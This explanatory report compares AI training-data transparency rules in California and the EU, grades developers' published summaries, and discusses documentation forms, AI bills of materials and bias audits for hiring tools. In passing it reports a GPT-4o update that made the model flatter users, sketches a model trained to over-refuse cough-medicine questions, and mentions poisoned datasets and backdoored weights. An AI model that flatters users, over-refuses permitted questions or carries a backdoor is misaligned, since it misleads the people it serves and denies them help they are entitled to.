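AB 2013 has no official form. The statute requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets and lists twelve items that it must include.

| AB 2013 item | Nearest part of the EU template | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | 2.1 to 2.6 | The EU does not require licensors' names |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | None | California only |
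| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges | 1.3 | Californian developers choose their own ranges |
| 4. Types of data points | 1.3 | California covers the types of labels |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | General descriptions in 2.1 and 2.2.2 | California requires a direct answer |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | 2.2 | Similar |
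| 7. Whether they include personal information | 2.1, 2.2.2 and 2.4 | California requires a direct answer |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None | California only |
| 9. Cleaning, processing or other changes, and their purpose | 3 | The EU covers only opt-outs and illegal content |
| 10. Period of collection, and whether it continues | 1.3 and 2.3 | California covers all datasets |
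| 11. Dates when the developer first used the datasets | None | California only |
| 12. Whether development uses synthetic data | 2.5 | The EU requires the names of models on the market |

California's law is broader in some respects. It defines training to include testing and validation, so Tern's developer would also have to cover its test datasets and describe its quality filters, which the EU template omits. But the statute does not require a list of domains, the name of a crawler or an account of opt-outs. For the fifth item, the developer could write only that its datasets include copyrighted material, as the datasets of almost any large model do.

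A company that must produce both documents can draw them from one inventory. For each dataset, the inventory would list the source, owner, licence, dates of collection and first use, size before and after filtering, and whether it contains personal data. Recording these details while collecting the data is much easier than reconstructing them later.

### The first summaries

The large developers were slow to publish their summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Google had released new models in the EU with only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards.

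A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz tried to find every summary for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four from smaller developers, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not have its title.

The researchers graded these five documents on 242 metrics, each a narrow question, such as whether the provider's name is present. An evaluator gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each metric, and the more important metrics carry more weight. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people could act on the information.

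| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Apertus, a family of open models, had the best summary. Its developers filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Microsoft left out the section on user data in its summary for Phi-4, and answered one question about its data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, the summary is not due until August 2027, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024.

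The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much it revealed. Metrics that do not apply are left out of the calculation. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed images, for which the template requires very little, so it could score highly with a short document. Most of the crawling metrics did not apply to Apertus either, according to the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where two of the three researchers work. A developer that crawls millions of sites can lose points on far more metrics.

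A low score also does not prove a breach, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who went further. One person graded each document and a second checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but the second person had already seen the first one's scores, so this is weak evidence that independent graders would agree. The researchers also could not check the answers against the training data, so a neat but false summary might have scored well.

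### What the leading developers have filed

Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries that month. The Lab had evaluated 38 of them and thought about 20 more were missing. The average grade was roughly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

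By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without a summary. The growth is partly due to Microsoft, which published 12 of the 16 summaries not yet graded, several of them for old models such as Phi-1. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too.

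All six of the developers that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

None of the six received a grade above C+ for transparency or above C for usefulness on any model. The highest grades went to smaller developers, many of them with open models, such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative.

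The list of missing summaries is less certain than the grades because it depends on when a new version needs its own summary. For example, the Lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro names that model as part of the same family. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be acceptable if Sol is based on Luna. A company can also be open in its own documents without having filled in the EU's form. IBM did very well in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the Lab has, more surprisingly, found no summary for any of its four listed models.

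OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. It selected the top size band for text, images, audio and video. For video, this means the model learned from more than a million hours, partly through transcripts and captions. OpenAI also named three of its own models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data.

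Other answers are harder to interpret. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it trained on user interactions with the model, but "Yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer would be misled. On licensing, OpenAI left "Yes" and "No" unticked and added a third box, "Other". It dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not explain who collected the early material. It also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although it cannot yet know what data it will add to them.

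In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it trained on "acquired physical texts", a phrase that could refer to a thousand books or ten million. It does not name the models that generated its synthetic data, saying only that some were its own unreleased models. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it does not specify a release.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models in one document. It names no public datasets. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of the summary is dated 2 July 2026. Maynard, who has been compiling the summaries into a database, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, and warns against reading a blank as "No". In *EU AI Act — AI training-data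 transparency*, Maynard places Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top size band for text, where OpenAI and Anthropic also put their models, so the bands do not help to compare the leading models.

The most serious omission is the list of domains. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe categories instead. Anthropic's entry lists technical documentation, reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites, including addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the entry doesn't show whether reddit.com was among the largest sources.

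For the section on crawled data, AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 65% for transparency but 24% for usefulness. The Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI 73% and 24%. Both companies describe their crawlers reasonably well. Website owners can use these descriptions to block the crawlers in future, but not to find out what they have already taken.

Vague wording is another common fault. On removing illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, so readers can't tell whether it used any of them for this model. Tern's developer could instead write: "We compared every document with two lists of known illegal material and deleted all matches before training." It could also name the exact Common Crawl releases and attach its domain list, since the template allows a downloadable file. At 20 characters per name, a list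 of 200,000 domains would take up about 4 megabytes.

The summaries are also hard to find. The Lab found some almost by accident, and OpenAI's was linked from a general help page about the AI Act. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend using the official title, following the template exactly, linking the summary from the model's other documents, and stating when a field does not apply.

### Is the template too coarse?

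Even a perfect summary would not tell most authors whether a developer had used their work. When the template came out, *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) described it as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), by the researchers behind the 242 metrics, acknowledges "significant shortcomings in the template" but calls it the best available chance to learn what the leading models are trained on.

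The European Commission considers that a list of individual works would go beyond what the law requires, mainly because of the law's wording. Article 53 requires a "summary", and the recital that explains it calls for a document that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The recital also requires the summary to take account of trade secrets, which is why the template uses broad bands and does not ask for a breakdown of the data mix.

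The Commission requires different levels of detail for different data sources. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. This is reasonable for a publisher that made a deal, but less so for its authors, who may never have seen the contract. The Commission asks for more detail about public datasets because their contents are not secret.

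The legal argument is a good reason not to list every work, but it is not a reason to stop the domain list at 10%. A list of all 2 million of Tern's domains would still be a summary, since it would not identify any individual page or author. Commercial confidentiality is the stronger reason for the limit. For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular site. This would solve much of the short-story writer's problem, but it is voluntary.

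The template's design does not explain the missing domain lists, though. The Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it settled on 10%, and it tells rights holders in its FAQ that they will receive "a list the top 10% of all domains". A description of categories does not seem to be enough, because the template instructs providers to list domain names and gives "example.com" as the format. The one argument in providers' favour is that the explanatory notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", which might suggest that a description is acceptable.

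The AI Office can check this without seeing any training data, because it only needs to see whether the document lists the names. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

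## Documenting the rest of the training process

A public summary, even one that lists every domain name, describes only the material a model learned from. Two companies could collect the same web pages and produce models that write differently and refuse different requests, because each company decides what to delete, what to repeat and which answers to reward. EU regulators and business customers can find out about some of these decisions, but the public depends mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

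### Decisions that a data summary omits

Filtering can remove much more of one dialect than another. In 2021 the AI researcher Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a dataset made from Common Crawl. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge's team estimated that this rule removed 42% of documents in African American English, but 6% of those in English typical of white Americans. A public summary that named only the source of the data would not show whether a developer had used this rule.

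The weighting of sources matters too. Source code makes up 400 billion of Tern's 12 trillion tokens, or 3%. If the company trains on the code four times and on everything else once, code makes up 12% of what the model processes (1.6 trillion tokens out of 13.2 trillion). Tern would probably get better at programming, but its summary would stay the same.

In post-training, a single line in the raters' instructions can change how a model answers. If raters must prefer a refusal to an incomplete answer, Tern will learn to refuse more questions about cough medicine. Developers also use other models as raters, and if one of these models scores long answers higher, Tern will learn to be long-winded. The EU template covers models that generate synthetic data but has no entry for models that only grade answers.

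OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. They do not show how much reward a model gets in training for following a particular rule.

### The Model Documentation Form

Two annexes to the EU AI Act set the minimum contents of the documents that Article 53 requires. *Annex XI* covers the documents for authorities, which must include the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the provider designed the model to optimise for, and how much computation and energy it used. *Annex XII* sets a shorter list for companies that build on the model. It includes how the provider curated the data, but not the training objectives.

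The Code of Practice combines the two lists in a single form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories may use or replace with their own document. Ticked boxes on the form show who may see each entry.

| Entry | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates, inputs and outputs, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
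| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Origin of the data, by category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and other data processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained, selected and annotated data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training stages, objectives and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
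| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

National authorities must request entries through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and can ask only for those that are strictly necessary. Signatories keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, possibly without anyone outside the company reading it.

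Downstream businesses receive their entries without having to show a need, but get little about training. The recommended lengths of the Form's seven descriptive entries on training and data add up to 2,000 words, of which only the 300 on data processing go to downstream businesses. Under the Code, these businesses can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The provider normally has 14 days to answer and can still protect its trade secrets. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which may help those that get no answer.

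The Form also has gaps. The Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires the documentation to include the model's evaluation results, but the Form has no entry for them. Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the details for downstream businesses, but the Form gives those businesses only a range. The raters' instructions could fill a manual, but the Form allows only 300 words for them and everything else about how the provider obtained and selected its data. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomes the entries on annotation and synthetic data but recommends adding information about the workers involved.

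Annex XI also requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation results, adversarial testing, and changes made through alignment and fine-tuning. Under the Code, they must send the AI Office a Model Report by the model's release, without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, the report covers the training method, the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). Providers publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

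Developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### AI bills of materials

The Form is written for people to read, which makes it slow to use in an emergency. Software companies already exchange machine-readable bills of materials, which list a product's parts, so that customers can search them when someone finds a flaw in a component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added models in 2023 and SPDX did so in 2024.

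An entry for Tern in CycloneDX might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Tern",
      "version": "2.0",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{"ref": "papers-2026-03"}]
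        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "papers-2026-03",
      "name": "Research papers",
      "version": "2026-03",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41bd..."}]
    }
  ]
}
```

A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file, so changing a single weight changes the hash. The entry also identifies the exact release of the dataset, which a name in a public summary may not do.

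Suppose the publisher of the research papers announces that an attacker planted harmful documents in the March release. A hospital group with 60 AI products could search their bills for "papers-2026-03" and find the four products that depend on it. Its security team could restrict those four the same day and ask the developers whether the documents had affected their models. Without the bills, the team would have to write to every supplier and wait for replies. The team can also calculate the hash of the weights on its own servers. If the result differs from the hash in the bill, somebody has replaced the file, either in an unrecorded update or in an attack.

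A matching hash shows only that the file is the one on the list. The developer may still have left out a dataset, and the original weights may already contain a backdoor. Customers of a closed model can't run the check because they have no file. The Form's entry on authenticity could have helped them, but only authorities receive it. For a model offered as a service, the provider can complete the entry with just a web address, which can stay the same when the provider changes the model.

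Neither annex requires a bill of materials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) that developers keep audit evidence traceable between model versions, training data and deployed systems, which is hard to do by hand. ODI recommends machine-readable documentation for datasets and suggests Croissant, a format it helps maintain.

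### What developers disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best comparison of voluntary disclosure. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Several indicators address matters that the EU's forms omit or cover only briefly, such as the instructions given to people who write training data, their pay and location, and whether the developer publishes a change log.

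Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, using AI agents to search for it and reviewing each finding by hand. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information only |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
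| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators; seven companies submitted reports |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies used their reports to publish information for the first time. The fall in 2025 was uneven. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. A change of indicators alone is unlikely to explain such different results.

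The scores also fall into three distinct groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The three leaders sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points for upstream resources as the others. Business customers may be better placed to insist on answers than members of the public. But the companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the ranking partly measures how much effort each company made for the index.

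Besides training data, developers disclosed least about training computation, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This matters to buyers who compare scores, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

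The results are now a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they are based on, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which have successors. Like the grades for public summaries, the scores measure whether a company disclosed information, not whether that information was true.

### A system card compared with the Form

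A system card is a longer document, similar to a model card, in which a laboratory reports its tests of a model and its safeguards. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, four months after the Code appeared.

| Subject | In the Form | In the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Categories | Similar categories, including paid contractors and users who opted in |
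| Data processing | A general description | Names deduplication and classification, without the rules |
| Training process | Stages, objectives and reasons for key choices | Pre-training, then feedback from people and from AI models; no reward weights |
| Human raters | Part of one entry | The kinds of work they do, but not their instructions |
| Parameters, data points, computation, energy | Figures | No figures |
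| Evaluation results | No entry | Most of the card's roughly 150 pages |

The card and the Form are nearly opposites. The card is detailed about how the finished model behaves in tests, including dangerous ones, and brief about how Anthropic produced that behaviour. A business choosing a model would learn more from the card than from the part of the Form it receives. A researcher who wanted to know why the model refuses a particular request would need the Form's entries on training, and even those might be too general. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has given regulators far more than it published.

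### One name, several models

All of these documents describe a model at one moment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had helped to weaken the reward that kept flattery in check. It also acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and a list of data sources would not have revealed the cause.

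Safeguards can change just as easily. Suppose that in early March a pharmacy tests and approves a chatbot built on Tern 2. The provider's internal record for the next few months might look like this:

| Date | Name customers see | Weights | System prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Tern 2 | 2.0 | 11 | 6 |
| 14 May | Tern 2 | 2.1, retrained under new instructions for raters | 11 | 6 |
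| 20 June | Tern 2 | 2.1 | 12 | 7, which blocks more medical questions |

By July, the pharmacy is relying on tests of a system that no longer exists. Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model. This normally keeps the weights unchanged, but the provider may still change the filter. A name can also cover several models at once. Mozilla notes that one widely used benchmark scored Anthropic's Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so a buyer cannot assume that the whole score came from one model.

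EU rules on documenting versions are stricter for higher-risk AI systems and models. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation of a high-risk system to show how the version relates to earlier ones. Annex XI has no such requirement for models. Signatories of the Code list a model's public versions and update the Form after relevant changes, but the Code does not require them to alert customers. For models with systemic risk, they must update the Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, which a stricter filter for cough medicine would not do. The update includes a change log and goes to the AI Office.

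The pharmacy can look for changes itself. Suppose Tern refused 4% of its customers' questions in March, and the pharmacy tries 200 new questions each week. It should expect about 8 refusals a week, though the number would usually vary between 3 and 13 by chance. If the new filter raises the rate to 10%, the pharmacy will see about 20 refusals and know that something is wrong. A rise to 5% would mean about 10 refusals, which it could not distinguish from an ordinary week.

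The provider could end this guesswork by including the version numbers of the weights, the system prompt and the filter with every answer. The pharmacy would then know when to repeat its tests, and the provider would not have to reveal what it had changed.

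## Reporting how bias was tested and reduced

The pharmacy's weekly count of refusals can show that its chatbot has become stricter, but not whether the extra refusals fall mainly on customers who write in Polish. To find out, the pharmacy would have to sort the questions by group and compare the results. A bias report describes such a comparison, what the developer changed because of it, and which differences remain.

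### From the decision to the remaining gap

A developer should first state which decision it is testing. The hiring tool sold in Paris and Los Angeles only scores applicants, and each retailer decides how to use the score. If one retailer interviews everyone who scores above 70 and the other everyone above 85, the tool could treat two groups alike at the first cut-off and very differently at the second.

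The developer then chooses the groups and the metrics. Comparing men with women, and Black applicants with white ones, can miss a problem that affects only Black women, so the report should cover combinations of groups where there are enough people in each. The developer should also choose its metrics before it sees any results, because there are dozens available and one of them will usually look good.

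A bias test needs applicants whose records were not used to train the model. If it reveals a gap between groups, the developer changes the tool and tests it again on new applicants, because a change tuned to the first set may not work for others. The report should give both sets of results, the number of people in each group, the gaps that remain and the groups the developer could not test.

### One test, several answers

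Suppose the hiring tool produces these results for 500 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 120 | 55 |
| Selected applicants | 90 | 42 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 72 | 33 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. The tool selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that US guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails this "four-fifths rule", though it is only a rule of thumb.

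The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants that the tool selects. It is 60% in both groups (72 of 120 and 33 of 55), so the tool meets the standard of equal true positive rates.

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that the tool selects. It is 10% in group A (18 of 180) and 6% in group B (9 of 145). The tool fails the standard of equal false positive rates because an unqualified applicant is more likely to be selected in group A.

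These results differ mainly because 40% of group A is qualified, compared with 27.5% of group B. If q is the qualified share of a group, then:

selection rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

If the tool had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, it would select 30% of group A and 23.75% of group B. The impact ratio would be 0.79, still just below the threshold.

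The impact ratio does not account for who is qualified. This is a weakness if the groups really differ in qualifications, but a strength if the employer's idea of "qualified" is unfair. Suppose 20 of the rejected applicants in group B could have done the job well, but the managers who labelled the test data marked them as unqualified. Counting them as qualified would lower group B's true positive rate from 60% to 44% (33 of 75).

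The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in true positive rates runs from −16 to +16 percentage points, and the interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.51 to 0.96. A report that gives only "0.70" or "60% in both groups" omits both this uncertainty and the other metrics.

A developer can also improve a metric without helping the people it is meant to help. The tool would have to select six more applicants from group B to reach an impact ratio of 0.80. The table compares the results if all six are qualified with the results if none are.

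| Metric | Group A | Group B, as tested | Group B, six more qualified | Group B, six more unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 79% | 81% | 69% |

In the last column, the tool does well on all three standards, but the number of qualified applicants who get an interview does not rise. Only the bottom row shows this. The retailer's managers would also meet more unqualified candidates from group B than before, which could strengthen any prejudice they already had.

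### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

The tool learned from 40,000 past applications. If 36,000 came from men and 4,000 from women, the company could collect more applications from women or give each of those 4,000 nine times the weight. It could also correct the labels, for example by asking a second person to rate past applicants without seeing their names. Deleting sex from the records is rarely enough, because a model can infer it from a first name, a women's college or a long gap in employment.

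The company can also change the training itself. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors, but the company can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × |TPR(A) − TPR(B)|

TPR is the true positive rate, and the company chooses the value of λ. When λ is zero, the gap between the groups has no effect on training. As λ rises, the model loses more accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "trained for fairness" unless the company also says which gap it penalised and what value of λ it used.

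Finally, the company can leave the model alone and change how the retailer uses its scores, for instance by lowering the cut-off for group B from 70 to 66. This is quick and works even on a closed model. But it treats people with the same score differently depending on their group, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids that problem but lets through more unqualified applicants from both groups.

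Suppose the company discovers that its tool marked people down for gaps in employment, which were more common in group B. It removes the employment dates and retrains the model. In a second test, on 500 new applicants with the same numbers in each group, the tool selects six more qualified people from group B. The company could report:

> We tested who would get an interview at a cut-off of 70. After we removed employment dates and retrained the model, the impact ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The tool now selects 71% of qualified applicants in group B and 60% in group A. The sample is small, so this gap could be due to chance. We had too few applicants over 60 to test for age bias, and no data on disability.

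### Representative data and Article 10

Some legal duties concern the data rather than the results. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, and the hiring tool illustrates both. Women wrote only a tenth of the applications, but the tool might still treat them fairly with suitable weights, although weighting adds no new information about them. If women had written half of the applications, matching their share of the workforce, but managers had turned down qualified women for years, a model trained on those managers' decisions would learn to do the same.

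A company that discloses only its data could therefore report a balanced dataset when its tool is unfair, or a skewed dataset when its tool is fair. According to Shen and colleagues, no transparency requirement covers reweighting done in the algorithm rather than in the data. That is true of public disclosures, but authorities can ask about design choices under Annex XI, and those could include reweighting.

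The AI Act's main rule on bias in high-risk systems also begins with the data. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must pay particular attention to feedback loops. If the retailer hires the people the tool recommends, and the company trains the next version on those hires, a small bias can grow.

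The datasets must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and suit the place where people will use it. For example, a tool trained on applications from California may not interpret French qualifications correctly. If a system, such as a fixed points formula, involves no model training, these rules apply only to the data used to test it.

Article 10 does not name a metric or set a maximum gap, so a provider could examine its data carefully, find nothing wrong and sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.70. The technical documentation and instructions for use should reveal some of this, but the provider chooses the metric. A buyer should therefore ask for the four counts in the first table above and calculate the other figures from them.

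### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, a company has to know who belongs to each. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the Council of the EU. The law firm VdA notes that the final version reinstated a requirement of strict necessity.

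In the AI Omnibus, the European Union put the new rule in Article 4a. A company may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only "exceptionally" and only where this is strictly necessary. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
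- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound to confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The rule already applies, so the company can test its hiring tool for ethnic bias well before Article 10 takes effect for such tools in December 2027. Given the first condition, it makes sense to start with a test that needs no sensitive data. The company could submit the same application twice, once under a typically French name and once under a typically Algerian one, and compare the scores. If the scores differed, it would have found a bias. If they matched, the tool might still penalise certain schools or neighbourhoods, and the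 company would have a better case for using real data on ethnic origin.

Two of the conditions make bias reports harder to check. An external auditor appears to be one of the "other parties" who are not allowed to access the data. The auditor could write the test code and have the company run it and return only the totals, but would then have to trust that the company had used complete records. The company must also delete the data, so nobody can later repeat the test on the same people. It should therefore keep the totals for each group, the test code and the model's version number.

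### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City provides the best evidence of what happens when a law requires companies to publish bias tests. Since July 2023, the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the people the tool assesses. The audit gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability.

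The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to who gets a job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, even if men get the ten highest scores and all ten interviews.

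For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because they may not have used such a tool, may have sent their notices by email or may have decided that the law did not cover them. The paper calls this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance".

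Employers can largely control whether the law covers them. It applies if they rely only on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, but one that gives the same score 30% and the interviews 35% each does not.

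Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. The risk of federal action has since fallen because an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but applicants can still sue.

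In a larger search that took hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas 96% of the ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. These figures can be reconciled because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one ratio below 0.8. Both samples may be too favourable, since employers with bad results are the least likely to publish them.

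The city's enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

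The agency struggled most when employers had neither published an audit nor disclosed that they used AI, according to a summary of the review reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

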